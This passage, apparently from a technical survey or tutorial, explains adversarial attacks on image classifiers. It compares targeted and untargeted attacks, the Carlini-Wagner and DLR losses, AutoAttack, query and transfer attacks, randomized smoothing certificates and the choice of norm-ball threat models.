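Carlini and Wagner kept the penalty method but looked for a better surrogate. Their ℓ2 attack solves

$$\min_{\delta} \; \|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot g(x+\delta), \qquad g(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} z_i(x') - z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\Big).$$

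With κ = 0, g is positive while some other class leads t, and zero once t ties or leads. After that, only the distance term matters, so the optimiser looks for a closer example. The parameter κ controls confidence by requiring t to lead every other class by at least κ, which makes t's softmax probability at least e^κ times as large as any other, or about 20 times for κ = 3. In the three-class example, an attack that targets B has to raise x₁ to 0.9 with κ = 0 and to 1.1 with κ = 0.2. The extra distance can be worthwhile if the attacker also wants the example to fool a second model.

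Here c multiplies the loss, not the distance, so Carlini and Wagner look for the smallest c for which the attack succeeds. They use 20 rounds of binary search, each with up to 10,000 steps of Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step sizes to past gradients. To keep each pixel between 0 and 1, they write it as x′_i = ½(tanh w_i + 1) and optimise w without limits.

Carlini and Wagner compared seven surrogates on MNIST. With random targets, the margin loss needed an average ℓ2 change of 3.47 and cross-entropy needed 4.35, and both always reached the target. They call cross-entropy the worst of the seven, although three of the others reached the target only about half the time. Those three use softmax probabilities, which barely change with small changes to the input when the classifier is confident. For one of them, c had to be about a million on average before the attack moved at all, and the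 attack then moved quickly towards the target, with the distance term having little effect.

For an untargeted attack in a fixed ball, the margin loss becomes

$$\max_{i \neq y} z_i(x') - z_y(x').$$

This is the success condition m_S from the previous section. It is positive exactly when the label is wrong, whereas no cross-entropy threshold separates right labels from wrong ones when there are more than two classes.

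### Why the two versions are not mirror images

It is tempting to think that pushing the classifier away from y and pulling it towards t are the same operation with the sign reversed. The gradients of cross-entropy show that they differ. The untargeted attack moves along

$$\nabla J(x,y) = \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \,(\nabla z_i - \nabla z_y),$$

and the targeted attack moves along

$$-\nabla J(x,t) = \sum_{i \neq t} p_i \,(\nabla z_t - \nabla z_i).$$

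The untargeted step lowers the logit of y relative to all the wrong classes, giving the most weight to those with the highest probability, although the attack succeeds once any one of their logits exceeds that of y. The targeted step raises the logit of t relative to every other class, including wrong classes whose logits are already lower than that of t. With only two classes, each sum has a single term and both steps point in the same direction.

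The two gradients also differ in size. If the classifier is very sure of y, every p_i in the first sum is close to zero, so the gradient nearly vanishes. In the second sum, p_y is close to 1, so the targeted attack still has a strong gradient to follow. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) notes that a computer may round the untargeted gradient to exactly zero, and PGD then does not move. Multiplying all the logits by a large constant can cause this without changing any predicted label. In one published CIFAR-10 defence, nearly all the gradient entries were zero. When Croce and Hein divided the logits by a constant, PGD began to work.

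The three-class example shows the effect of the difference in direction. Its logits are z_A = 1.4, z_B = 0.5 + x₁ and z_C = x₁ + x₂, the starting point is (0, 0), and the true label is A. An ℓ2 ball of radius 0.95 centered there contains points that the classifier labels B, because the distance to B is 0.90, but none that it labels C, because the distance to C is 0.99.

At the start, softmax gives A, B and C probabilities of about 0.605, 0.246 and 0.149. The gradient of z_A is zero, that of z_B is (1, 0) and that of z_C is (1, 1). The untargeted direction is therefore

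$$0.246\,(1,0) + 0.149\,(1,1) = (0.395,\, 0.149),$$

and the direction towards B is

$$(1,0) - (0.395,\, 0.149) = (0.605,\, -0.149).$$

The untargeted step raises x₂ because that helps C, while the step towards B lowers x₂ because that hurts C. Scaling each direction to length 0.95 gives the end points of the two one-step attacks. The table compares these end points with the best points in the ball under three surrogate losses.

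| Attack | End point | z_A | z_B | z_C | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy on A, one step up | (0.89, 0.34) | 1.40 | 1.39 | 1.22 | A |
| Cross-entropy on A, exact maximum | (0.86, 0.41) | 1.40 | 1.36 | 1.27 | A |
| Cross-entropy on B, one step down | (0.92, −0.23) | 1.40 | 1.42 | 0.69 | B |
| Cross-entropy on B, exact minimum | (0.88, −0.36) | 1.40 | 1.38 | 0.52 | A |
| Margin loss, exact maximum | (0.95, 0) | 1.40 | 1.45 | 0.95 | B |

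B has the highest score only where x₁ is above 0.9. Within a ball of radius 0.95, x₂ must then be between about −0.30 and 0.30. The untargeted step raises x₂ too much, so x₁ falls just short of 0.9. The step towards B also changes x₂ unnecessarily, lowering it, but by a smaller amount, so x₁ passes 0.9.

More computation does not make the untargeted attack succeed. At the exact maximum of its loss, A has a probability of 35.3%, B 33.8% and C 30.9%, so the classifier is still right. At (0.95, 0), A has 37.2% and B has 39.1%, so the classifier wrongly outputs B. The loss is still higher at the first point, because cross-entropy on A depends only on A's probability, which is lower there.

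A targeted attack on B also fails if it minimizes the cross-entropy loss exactly. At the minimum, B has a probability of 40.9%, higher than at (0.95, 0), but part of that gain comes from C, and A is still ahead with 41.8%. The one-step attack succeeded because it stopped before reaching the optimum. The margin loss succeeds because it compares A only with its strongest competitor and ignores C. The problem is therefore the use of cross-entropy as a surrogate, whichever label it is applied to.

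The same calculation is a counterexample to Szegedy and colleagues' claim that their penalty method would be exact if the loss were convex. Cross-entropy is convex here because the logits are linear. As c falls, the solutions of the penalty problem first reach B at about (0.90, −0.38), at a distance of 0.975, but the nearest point on the boundary with B is only 0.90 away.

The margin loss can also fail, because it has a second local maximum at (0.67, 0.67), where C is the strongest competitor but still 0.06 behind A. PGD with small steps ends there if it starts where C's logit is above B's, which means x₂ > 0.5. A random start fails about 18% of the time, because that region makes up that share of the ball. An attacker who raised only z_B − z_A would reach (0.95, 0) from any starting point.

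### Attacking many targets in turn

An untargeted attack succeeds wherever any targeted attack would, so it should be at least as easy as any of them. Carlini and colleagues accept this in theory but recommend trying both, because targeting each wrong class in turn sometimes works better in practice. They attribute this to the difference between lowering confidence in y and raising it in t.

Kurakin and colleagues tested both kinds of iterated attack at ε = 16 on an undefended ImageNet model with 78.3% accuracy. The untargeted attack left 25.9% of the pictures correctly classified, while the attack targeting the least likely class left only 0.7%. Any wrong label counted as a success for both attacks, so the targeted attack was far better at the untargeted goal, even though it aimed at what looked like the hardest class. Vanishing gradients may partly explain this. Under the untargeted attack,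 the true label was among the model's top five guesses for 28.8% of the pictures, barely more than the 25.9% for which it came first. In most pictures, the true label had either stayed first or dropped out of the top five, as one would expect if the attack had made no progress on the pictures the model classified confidently.

Gowal and colleagues do this systematically in MultiTargeted, which runs PGD once for each wrong class t, or only for those with the highest logits. Each run maximises

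$$z_t(x') - z_y(x').$$

This loss ignores every class except t and y, which is safe because any wrong label counts as a success.

They tested the idea on a million random linear classifiers with one input and three classes. Whenever an error was possible, two MultiTargeted runs always found it, while two runs of ordinary PGD from random starting points found it 96.16% of the time. PGD failed only when just one of the two wrong classes was within reach. It found the error in 92.39% of those cases and missed the rest because some starting points led it towards the unreachable class, as in the three-class example. A good defence puts most wrong classes out of reach, so this failure should be more common on robust models.

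In the neural network tests, both attacks got the same amount of computation. MultiTargeted reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model to 44.05%, against 44.51% for carefully tuned PGD. The gap is small, but extra restarts of ordinary PGD did not close it. Of two defended ImageNet networks, the one with special denoising layers looked more robust than the plain one under ordinary PGD, but the two looked about equal under MultiTargeted.

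On Mądry and colleagues' MNIST model, however, ordinary PGD did slightly better, lowering accuracy to 88.21% rather than 88.43%. Gowal and colleagues found that this model, unlike the CIFAR-10 models, is far from linear around the test pictures, so even a run aimed at the best target class can get stuck. Using the computation for new starting points is then more useful.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein wanted a test that other researchers could run without tuning. They first automated the choice of PGD's step size, which has a large effect on the result. Their version, Auto-PGD, starts with steps of 2ε to explore the ball. At fixed checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the loss or if the highest loss found has stopped increasing. After halving, it continues from the best point so far.

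They also proposed a new surrogate, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = \frac{\max_{k \neq y} z_k - z_y}{z_{\text{first}} - z_{\text{third}}},$$

where z_first and z_third are the highest and third-highest logits. The numerator is the margin loss. The denominator cancels any constant that multiplies all the logits, so a defender cannot weaken the attack by rescaling them. The targeted version puts z_t in place of the maximum and uses the average of the third- and fourth-highest logits in the denominator, so it needs at least four classes.

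AutoAttack combines four attacks and counts a picture as broken if any of them succeeds:

- Auto-PGD on untargeted cross-entropy;
- Auto-PGD on the targeted DLR loss, run against the nine highest-scoring wrong classes;
- FAB, a minimum-distance attack, run against the same number of targets;
- Square Attack, a black-box attack that tries random changes and uses no gradients, with 5,000 queries.

Two of the four attacks are therefore targeted, although the suite measures untargeted robustness. The suite uses targeted FAB partly because the untargeted version needs the gradients of all K logits at every step, which is impractical with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The other reason for using targeted versions is their strength. Croce and Hein ran targeted and untargeted versions of Auto-PGD (with the DLR loss) and FAB on published defences. The table counts the models on which the targeted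 version left a lower robust accuracy. CIFAR-100 is a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes.

| Dataset | Models | Auto-PGD: targeted stronger | Change in robust accuracy (points) | FAB: targeted stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32 | 31 | −12.48 to +1.07 | 29 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2 | 2 | −3.18 to −1.27 | not run |
| ImageNet | 2 | 2 | −4.3 to −2.6 | not run |
| MNIST | 9 | 2 | −0.38 to +1.41 | 1 |

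The comparison somewhat favours the targeted versions, because they had nine runs per picture and the untargeted ones had five. But Gowal and colleagues' experiments with equal computation suggest that the extra runs are not the whole explanation, and the researchers found the same reversal on MNIST.

The choice of loss can matter much more than targeting. One CIFAR-10 defence kept an accuracy of 89.48% under Auto-PGD with untargeted cross-entropy. Untargeted DLR reduced this to 0.49%, and targeted DLR reduced it to zero. For the defence with vanishing gradients, the three accuracies were 79.67%, 44.50% and 41.16%. Croce and Hein nevertheless kept untargeted cross-entropy in the suite, partly because it worked best on defences that add randomness to the classifier.

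*Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) supports using several losses. In its tests, the margin loss was the most reliable on average but sometimes did worse than cross-entropy. Switching from cross-entropy to the margin or DLR loss during a run lowered robust accuracy by a further 1.05 or 1.39 points on average.

Gradient-based attacks can also fail altogether. On one CIFAR-10 model, targeted Auto-PGD reduced accuracy to 32.34%, and FAB did not reduce it from the original 79.28%. Square Attack, which does not use gradients, reduced it to 20.44%. The four attacks in AutoAttack together reduced it to 18.50%, compared with the 52.4% that the model's developers had reported. Across 49 deterministic models, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers for all but one, and the difference was more than 10 points for 13 of them.

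AutoAttack has since become the usual test for image classifiers under ℓ∞ and ℓ2, and it still was in 2025. Croce and Hein proposed it as a minimum test for every new defence. Carlini and colleagues had already explained that a fixed set of attacks cannot be enough, because its designers could only tune it against the defences that existed at the time. They ask anyone who proposes a defence to study how it might make the standard attacks fail, and then to write an attack that avoids that failure.

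## How much harder is it to force a chosen label?

Forcing a particular wrong label is harder than causing any error, and how much harder depends on the attacker's access to the model. With full access, good attacks nearly always reach the chosen label, but they have to change the picture more than an untargeted attack would. Attackers who can only query the model need many more queries to force a chosen label. Attackers with no access have to build their examples on another model, and these examples often cause an error but much less often the chosen one.

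### The size of the change

In 2016, Carlini and Wagner made an early comparison for attackers with full access to the model. The table gives the average change their attacks needed to reach the easiest wrong label, a random one and the hardest one. Each attack succeeded on every picture.

| Dataset | Norm | Easiest label | Random label | Hardest label | Hardest ÷ easiest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
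| MNIST | ℓ0 | 8.5 | 16 | 33 | 3.9 |
| MNIST | ℓ2 | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 | 1.9 |
| MNIST | ℓ∞ | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 1.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ0 | 5.9 | 13 | 24 | 4.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 3.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 0.0092 | 0.013 | 0.019 | 2.1 |
| ImageNet | ℓ0 | 48 | 410 | 5,200 | 108 |
| ImageNet | ℓ2 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 | 6.9 |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞ | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.01 | 2.5 |

For ImageNet, the paper labels the easiest case "untargeted" and the hardest "least likely", although its text describes them as the best and worst of 100 sampled targets.

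Under ℓ2 and ℓ∞, the hardest label needed about two to seven times as large a change as the easiest. The gap was far wider under ℓ0 on ImageNet, where the easiest label took 48 changed pixels and the hardest took 5,200, or about 6% of the picture. The ratios vary between experiments. When Carlini and Wagner compared surrogate losses on MNIST, attacks using the margin loss needed ℓ2 changes of 1.94 for the easiest label and 6.03 for the hardest, a ratio of 3.1, compared with 1.9 in another experiment.

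Carlini and Wagner also wrote that they could give an ImageNet picture any label by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel. On average, though, only the easiest label took a change that small, about 0.004, or one brightness level out of 255. A random label took about one and a half levels and the hardest about two and a half.

Some of the apparent difficulty of targeted attacks came from weak algorithms. On ImageNet, the fast gradient sign method always found an error when it could use any ε, but it reached a random label for only 2% of the pictures and the hardest label for none. Its iterated version reached a random label for 99% of the pictures, with an average change of 0.01, and the hardest label for 98%, with an average change of 0.03. Carlini and Wagner's attack always succeeded, with average changes of 0.006 for a random label and 0.01 for the hardest. All three attacks needed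 a change of 0.004 for the easiest label, so better optimisation mainly helped the targeted attacks.

In 2018, Weng and colleagues compared attacks that targeted the runner-up label, a random label and the least likely label. With Carlini and Wagner's attack on three ImageNet networks, the average ℓ∞ change was 0.006 to 0.010 for the runner-up, 0.018 to 0.025 for a random label and 0.023 to 0.031 for the least likely one. The order was the same on a convolutional MNIST network, but the relative gap was much smaller, with averages of 0.451, 0.550 and 0.601. An iterated gradient-sign attack showed almost no gap on ImageNet, with averages between 0.010 and 0.015 for all three types of target. But the smallest ε they tried with this attack was 0.01, so it could easily have missed smaller changes that reach the runner-up.

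### The number of queries

An attacker who sees only the winning label cannot compute a gradient. Such an attacker usually starts from a picture that already has an acceptable label and moves it towards the original, using queries to check that the label stays acceptable. An untargeted attack can start from almost any picture of something else. A targeted attack has to start from an input that the classifier labels t and stay inside the region R_t. Because R_t is only part of the region allowed in an untargeted attack, more of the attempted moves fail. Attackers who see the scores can instead track the margin as it grows, but they still have to estimate which direction increases it fastest.

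Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *BlackboxBench*, ran 29 query attacks under common conditions. On ImageNet they used 1,000 pictures, one from each class, and set the same limit on the size of the change for untargeted and targeted attacks: 0.03 under ℓ∞ or 3 under ℓ2. The target was the label with the median logit, midway in the model's ranking of classes. They allowed 10,000 queries per picture for untargeted attacks and 100,000 for targeted ones, because most targeted attacks would not have produced a single adversarial example with 10,000. The targeted attacks still succeeded less often, and they used more queries.

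The researchers chose the two limits as round numbers, so the tenfold difference does not show that a targeted attack needs ten times as many queries. The actual number depends heavily on the method. Zheng and colleagues also ran targeted ℓ∞ attacks on defended ImageNet models. Among the attacks that use only the label, two that search at random succeeded on more than 70% of the pictures under every defence. Three that estimate gradients succeeded on about 40%, and two others often failed on every picture. The attacks that use the scores took from a few thousand queries to between 30,000 and 40,000.

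The most efficient score-based attacks, both untargeted and targeted, combined queries to the model under attack with the attacker's own model. The attacker gets a rough gradient from their own model, then uses the queries to correct it.

### Success on a model the attacker never saw

Attackers who cannot query a model can still attack a surrogate, a stand-in model that they have trained or downloaded, and hope that the result also fools the real model. Researchers call this effect transfer. An untargeted example transfers if the real model also makes an error. A targeted example transfers fully only if the real model outputs the same chosen label t.

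Zheng and colleagues built adversarial examples on one ImageNet network, ResNet-50, and measured the average success of 30 transfer attacks across 17 networks. The targeted attacks were less successful than the untargeted ones, even though they had larger budgets (0.06 instead of 0.03 in ℓ∞, and 6 instead of 3 in ℓ2), generally ran for more steps, and used a loss based on the logits instead of cross-entropy. The paper prints the 0.06 as an ℓ2 budget, apparently by mistake. In a separate test, the best pair of untargeted methods reached an average success rate of 78.5% with the smaller ℓ∞ budget.

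A common explanation is that different networks learn similar boundaries around the original class but arrange the other classes differently beyond them. If so, a perturbation that moves an input out of the "cat" region on one network will usually do the same on another, but the two networks may assign it different new labels.

The three-class example from earlier shows how this can happen. The logits of the first classifier are z_A = 1.4, z_B = 0.5 + x₁ and z_C = x₁ + x₂. Suppose a second classifier is the same except that

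$$z_C = 3(x_1 + x_2) - 2.8.$$

In both classifiers, C overtakes A exactly when x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1.4. They therefore agree everywhere on whether an input belongs to A, so every untargeted example transfers between them. But at (1.2, 0.4), the logits of A, B and C are 1.4, 1.7 and 1.6 on the first classifier and 1.4, 1.7 and 2.0 on the second. An attacker who aimed for B would succeed on the first and get C on the second.

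Evidence from real networks supports this explanation only in part. Zheng and colleagues found that networks don't always share the boundary around the original class. Untargeted examples transferred very poorly between ordinary networks and adversarially trained ones, which learn from attacked pictures. Design alone didn't predict transfer reliably either. Transfer was high between ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, and Swin, a transformer, although their designs are quite different. The researchers could predict transfer better by comparing the changes that attacks make on each network, because pairs with similar changes had high transfer rates. This comparison covers only untargeted attacks, so we can't tell from it how similar the arrangement of the other classes is.

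Different networks must arrange the other classes in at least partly similar ways. The most successful targeted transfer attacks, which fine-tune the surrogate model or generate many variants of it, greatly narrowed the gap with untargeted attacks. If the networks had nothing in common beyond the first boundary, a better surrogate would not help an attacker reach the same label on all of them.

In one of Zheng and colleagues' examples, the unseen model labeled a picture of a dam a "jellyfish" and finally a "bubble" as they raised the attack's ℓ∞ budget to 0.12, and the added pattern began to look like bubbles. This is a single picture with a large change, but it also suggests that a label transfers more easily when the change contains visible features of that class.

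### Which attack is "stronger"?

Researchers can rank targeted and untargeted attacks in opposite orders because "stronger" can mean that the attacker gains more or that the attack works more often. Carlini and Wagner call untargeted attacks less powerful because the attacker causes an error but cannot choose which one. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, targeted attacks succeeded less often than untargeted ones, so they rank lower by success rate.

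The two rankings are compatible, since every targeted success is also an untargeted success. Suppose an attack aims for "bus" on 1,000 pictures, and the classifier outputs "bus" for 300 of them, another wrong label for 200 and the right label for 500. The attack's targeted success rate is 30%, and its untargeted success rate is 50%. Which rate matters more depends on whether someone needs the label "bus" or is counting all errors.

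People also call an attack strong if it is good at finding errors of any kind. A targeted attack can outperform others on this measure, as Kurakin and colleagues' least-likely attack did, but the measure doesn't count how often the attack reached its target.

### The number and closeness of the labels

The gap between the two goals also depends on the list of labels. Suppose a classifier correctly labels a picture of a husky, and the nearest input that it labels "malamute" is 0.2 away, while the nearest that it labels "bus" is 0.9 away. The untargeted distance is 0.2, and forcing "bus" takes a change 4.5 times as large. If we merge the two breeds into one label, "dog", without altering the network, and "bus" is the only other class, the untargeted distance rises to 0.9, the same as the targeted one. At ε = 0.5, the picture fails the robustness test with the breed labels but passes it with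 the merged label.

An attacker who wants the husky classified as anything but a dog falls between the untargeted and targeted cases. A test that counts any change of breed as a success would overstate the danger from this attacker, and one that counts only "bus" would understate it.

More labels also give an untargeted attack more chances. Suppose each of the K − 1 wrong labels is within reach with probability q, independently of the others. An attack on a random label succeeds with probability q, and an untargeted attack succeeds with probability

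$$1 - (1-q)^{K-1}.$$

With q = 1%, this is about 8.6% for ten classes and 99.996% for 1,000. Similar classes tend to be within reach together, so real labels are not independent, and adding labels has a smaller effect than in this calculation.

Carlini and Wagner's results fit this pattern. Under ℓ2, the ratio between the hardest and easiest labels was 6.9 on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, but 1.9 on MNIST and 3.0 on CIFAR-10. The last two both have ten classes, so the number of labels doesn't fully explain the ratio. Closeness between classes matters even among ten digits. Turning a 7 into a 6 was one of the few ℓ2 attacks on MNIST that produced an image people could tell from the original.

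Small untargeted changes often lead to a related label. In one example from Zheng and colleagues, an ℓ∞ change of only 0.01 changed the label of a picture from "dam" to "groyne", a similar structure built out from a shore. In another, the label changed from squirrel to beaver. This also makes targeted success rates hard to compare across datasets, because a random target on ImageNet is usually unrelated to the picture, while on a dataset of dog breeds it would always be another dog.

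### Why every label may be within reach

Although some labels are harder to reach than others, Carlini and Wagner's attacks reached every target they tried on undefended networks. Starting from a completely black picture, the attacks produced inputs that the network classified as each digit, though none looked like that digit. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) argue that targeted attacks succeed because the set of inputs that a network confidently gives a label is so large that any picture lies close to it.

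They call this set the network's perceptual manifold for a class c and define it as all inputs for which the network gives c a probability above 0.9. To sample it, they start from random noise and follow the gradient that raises the probability of c until it passes 0.9. This is a targeted attack with no limit on how far the input can move from the starting noise.

They then measure how many directions the samples vary in. Let λ₁ … λ_D be the variances of the samples along their D principal directions. The participation ratio is

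$$d_{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}.$$

It equals D if the variance is the same in every direction, and 1 if all the samples lie on a line.

On CIFAR-10, where each picture has 3,072 numbers, an ordinary network with no robust accuracy had a participation ratio of about 3,060, compared with about 10 for the real pictures of a class. On ImageNet, an ordinary network had a ratio of over 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for real pictures. CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text, had a ratio of over 135,000, whether the text was "a photo of a bedroom" or a string of random letters. Nearly all the samples from ordinary networks look like noise to a person.

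Salvatore and colleagues also compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks. Those with higher robust accuracy had lower participation ratios, and the search moved further from random noise to reach their manifolds. The most robust networks still had ratios of about 250. In one network with a robust accuracy of 71%, people could recognise samples from the classes with the lowest ratios, between 80 and 140, as a deer, a dog and a horse.

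The researchers infer that high dimension causes the vulnerability. They support this with a simplified model in which the manifold is an ellipsoid of dimension d placed at random in the box of possible pictures. The expected squared distance from a random point to it is roughly

$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\left(0, \sqrt{\frac{d}{6}} - R\right)^2,$$

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. As d grows, the ellipsoid leaves fewer directions in which a point can be far away from it. In their simulation with D = 3,072, the squared distance fell from about 500 for low dimensions to about 50 for the full dimension.

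A squared distance of 50 is still large for an adversarial example. The usual CIFAR-10 ball allows each pixel value to change by 8/255, so its corners are at a squared ℓ2 distance of only about 3 from the centre. In the model, then, dimension can bring a manifold closer, but not within the ball. The distances measured on real networks are better evidence, since they fell towards zero as the participation ratio rose. Most of these measurements start from random noise, but Salvatore and colleagues also checked real pictures for one class, "truck", and found slightly shorter distances that varied between networks in much the same way.

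The participation ratio is also weaker evidence of size than it seems. Shrinking all the samples towards their average by a factor of 1,000 would leave it unchanged, so a high ratio does not prove that the manifold fills much of the space. The random noise at the start of the search also has a ratio of nearly 3,072. If the search reaches a probability of 0.9 after a tiny step, the samples are still almost pure noise and keep that ratio. The high ratio and the short distance may then both occur because the search did not have to go far.

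The comparison of 18 networks shows only a correlation, and it measures robust accuracy with untargeted attacks. The theory, however, predicts how close each label is, so comparing classes within one network would be a more direct test. Salvatore and colleagues found that the participation ratio varies considerably between classes, so labels with higher ratios should be easier targets for an attack that starts from a real picture.

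## Why is similarity defined by a ball around the input?

Carlini and colleagues defend the ε-ball because it is well defined, but they call it "highly limited" as a model of real attackers. Researchers who recommend it do not claim that it captures what people mean by "similar".

Defining similarity by a ball around the input makes a claim of robustness easy to check. Suppose a company claims that nobody can fool its classifier with a change that leaves a picture looking the same. If a critic finds an altered picture that fools it, the company can reply that the picture looks different, and only a panel of people could settle the argument. If the claim instead covers every change of at most 8/255 to each pixel value, the critic can publish the altered picture, and anyone can subtract the original, check that the largest difference is within the limit, and run the classifier. Carlini and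 colleagues treat the ability to test a claim this way as a basic requirement of science. They write that without a stated threat model, claims of robustness are usually either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

A fixed ball also makes results comparable, because two groups that attack different models at the same radius and on the same test pictures are measuring the same quantity. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) name this as the benefit of the convention in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, although they study what it leaves out.

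The ball is also easy to search. It is convex for every p ≥ 1, so after each step of PGD there is exactly one nearest point inside it, which usually takes little arithmetic to find. Nobody has a comparable method for finding the nearest picture that a person would call the same. The nearest point in the ball is still unique and easy to find when several limits apply at once. Shirian and colleagues limit the total change, the largest single change and the range of pixel values together. They project onto this set by shrinking every entry of the change towards zero by the same amount λ, clipping the result to the allowed range, and adjusting λ until the total change is within its limit. For example, with a total of 0.5 and a cap of 0.25, the change (0.5, 0.3, −0.1, 0) becomes (0.25, 0.225, −0.025, 0) at λ = 0.075.

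### Proofs about the whole ball

A failed attack does not show that the label is constant throughout a ball, but a certificate does. Randomized smoothing, the vote over noisy copies that we met in connection with targeted certificates, provides one for any classifier f. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of σ = 0.5, the winning label gets a share p_A = 0.9 of the votes, and the runner-up gets p_B = 0.1. The vote then has the same winner for every change with an ℓ2 size below

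$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right] \approx 0.25 \times 2.56 \approx 0.64,$$

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution.

The proof works because moving the picture by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. If δ is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily and the votes cannot change much. The worst possible f has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, because the shift then carries as many copies as possible across it. In that case the winner's share falls to

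$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right),$$

and the runner-up's share rises by the same rule with a plus sign. In the example, a change of length 0.3 could at worst reduce the winner from 90% to 75% and raise the runner-up from 10% to 25%. At 0.64 they would tie at 50%. The argument uses only the vote shares, so f can be a network of any size. It leads to an ℓ2 ball because Gaussian noise spreads equally in all directions, which makes the length of δ the only thing that matters.

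The certificate applies only to the vote, so f may still change its label on individual points in the ball. It guarantees that the vote's label stays the same within the ball, but that label may be wrong. If the vote labels a picture of a cat as a dog, it will give the same wrong label to that cat everywhere within 0.64. If some picture in the ball has a different true label from x, the smoothed classifier must get at least one of the two wrong. Beyond 0.64, the label may change.

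Estimating the vote shares from a finite number of noisy copies also limits the radius. If 100 copies all receive the same label, we can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that the label's true share is at least 93.3%, which gives a radius of 0.75 at σ = 0.5. If 100,000 copies all agree, the radius rises to about 1.9. A larger σ increases the radius for given vote shares, but f then has to recognise noisier pictures.

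### Few large changes or many tiny ones

Each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture is a whole-number brightness level from 0 to 255. The table shows how far an attacker can move these values under three norms, either by putting the whole budget into one value or by sharing it equally among all of them. Shirian and colleagues use the ℓ1 budget of 4 for CIFAR-10.

| Ball | Largest change to one value | Equal change to all 3,072 values |
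|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, radius 8/255 | 8 levels | 8 levels |
| ℓ2, radius 0.5 | 127 levels | 2.3 levels |
| ℓ1, radius 4 | 255 levels | 0.3 levels |

Under ℓ∞, the attacker can change every value slightly but cannot turn a single black pixel white. Under ℓ1, the attacker can change four values across their full range, but an equal change to every value would be so small that rounding the image to whole levels would erase it. An ℓ0 budget of k lets the attacker change up to k values by any amount. The ℓ2 ball lies between these extremes.

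Except in the ℓ∞ case, the radius is a poor guide to how an attack will spread the change across the input. ℓ1 attacks tend to concentrate it on a few values, and Shirian and colleagues tested whether this is necessary. They kept the ℓ1 budget fixed, capped the change to any one value, and ran three attacks on undefended models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. In all 18 settings, some cap of 32/255 or less preserved at least 95% of the attack's original success rate. The largest change to any one value typically fell by 80%. One attack on an ImageNet network succeeded on 89% of the pictures without a cap and on 85% with a cap of 4/255. The concentration was therefore largely due to the algorithms, not the ℓ1 budget. Results varied more on adversarially trained models, and no single cap suited every attack and model.

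### The customary radii and how they convert

For a change δ to n values,

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \|\delta\|_2 \le \sqrt{n}\,\|\delta\|_\infty.$$

The left inequality becomes an equality if only one value changes, and the right one if all of them change by the same amount. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 therefore gives an ℓ2 change of √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74. The next table gives the radii that most papers use and the ℓ2 length of the longest change in each ℓ∞ ball.

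| Dataset | Values per picture | Usual ℓ∞ radius | Longest ℓ2 change in that ball | Usual ℓ2 radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.3 | 8.40 | varies |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 8/255 | 1.74 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 4/255 | 6.09 | 3 |

On CIFAR-10, neither the usual ℓ∞ ball nor the usual ℓ2 ball contains the other. The corners of the ℓ∞ ball are about 3.5 times as far from the input as the ℓ2 ball allows, and the ℓ2 ball allows a single value to change 16 times as much as the ℓ∞ ball does.

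Whether the ℓ∞ or the ℓ2 ball helps an attacker more depends on the classifier. If the true class's lead changes linearly with slope v, an attacker can reduce it by up to (8/255)‖v‖₁ in the ℓ∞ ball and by up to 0.5‖v‖₂ in the ℓ2 ball. Suppose v has the same magnitude on k input values and is zero elsewhere. The ℓ∞ attacker then does better if k is greater than 254, and the ℓ2 attacker does better otherwise. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) calls the ℓ2 ball the weaker threat. This would be expected if networks depend on far more than 254 of the 3,072 input values.

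Because of the factor √n, a proof of robustness in one norm may guarantee little in another. The certificate in the example has a radius of 0.64, which covers the whole ℓ2 ball usually used on CIFAR-10. To cover the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255, it would need a radius of 1.74, and at σ = 0.5 about 99.97% of the noisy copies would have to receive the same label. On ImageNet, a radius of 0.64 guarantees robustness only to ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.4 brightness levels, which is less than the smallest change an ordinary image file can store.

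The same arithmetic matters when researchers try to break a defence. Carlini and colleagues imagine a paper that claims robustness to ℓ2 changes of up to 1.5. They write that an adversarial example with an ℓ∞ change below 0.1 would be useful to know about but would not refute the claim. On MNIST, such a change can have an ℓ2 length of up to 2.8, well outside the claimed radius of 1.5.

### Where the radii came from

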